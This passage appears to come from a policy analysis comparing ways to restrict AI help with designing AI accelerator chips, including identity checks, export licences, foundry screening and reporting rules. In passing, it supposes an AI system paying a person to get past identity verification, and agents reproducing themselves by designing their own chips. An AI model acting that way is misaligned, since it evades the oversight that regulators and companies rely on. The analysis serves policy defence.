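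Verifying customers' identities would let most engineers keep working. A company could offer general Verilog help to everyone and reserve help with complete accelerators for customers it has identified. EDA companies already know who licenses their tools. This would stop anonymous users and restricted firms that apply under their own names, but not people using open-weight models or intermediaries like the shell company Huawei used. Hickey and Hsu, who designed chips with ordinary consumer subscriptions, might have had to prove who they were. An AI system acting alone would face an obstacle, although it could pay a person to open the account. Acceleration would continue, because the companies using AI to design AI chips would pass the checks.

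An export licence requirement would apply to American companies whose AI models answer customers abroad. It makes most sense for complete designs above the performance threshold, where the law arguably requires a licence already. It would not cover published designs, downloaded models or restricted buyers who work through someone in the United States. A licensing office can review a few hundred designs a year, but not millions of answers about single circuits. Requiring licences for those answers too would therefore effectively ban most foreign customers, including those in allied countries, and give them a reason to switch to Chinese models.

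Stricter foundry checks would stop unknown buyers and restricted buyers that don't hide their identity well enough. They would miss chips made by SMIC, designs loaded onto FPGAs and any AI system that works through an established customer. Foundries already check some advanced chips, so the extra cost would be mostly staff to investigate owners and intended uses. New companies would wait longer for their first chips. The checks would not slow an established company that uses AI models to design the chips they run on, unless the government also limited how many accelerators the company could order.

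A reporting requirement would not stop anyone from using AI to design chips. A company might have to tell a regulator which stages agents carried out, how long each took and how people checked the results. This would help regulators assess the risk of acceleration, because no company has published a proper comparison of chips designed with and without AI. Deciding which projects are "AI-led" would be difficult, since nearly every chip team may soon use agents somewhere. A simpler rule would cover every accelerator above a certain performance and require companies to report how much AI contributed. It would do little to limit spread, because it would miss secret projects and those in countries without the rule. It would also give little warning of reproduction, unless an honest company noticed its agents behaving oddly.

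Without a special rule, the Entity List, the existing foundry presumption and the AI companies' own bans on customers in China would still apply, but they would stop only the people they stop now. The main objection to this option is that writing a rule and training staff to enforce it could take longer than the next few improvements in models. That is a good reason to prepare, but not to start with refusals, which would affect more ordinary engineers and fewer dangerous projects than the other options. Stricter foundry checks and a modest reporting rule would be useful even if models never become good at designing whole chips, since foundries also have to catch human designers working for restricted companies.
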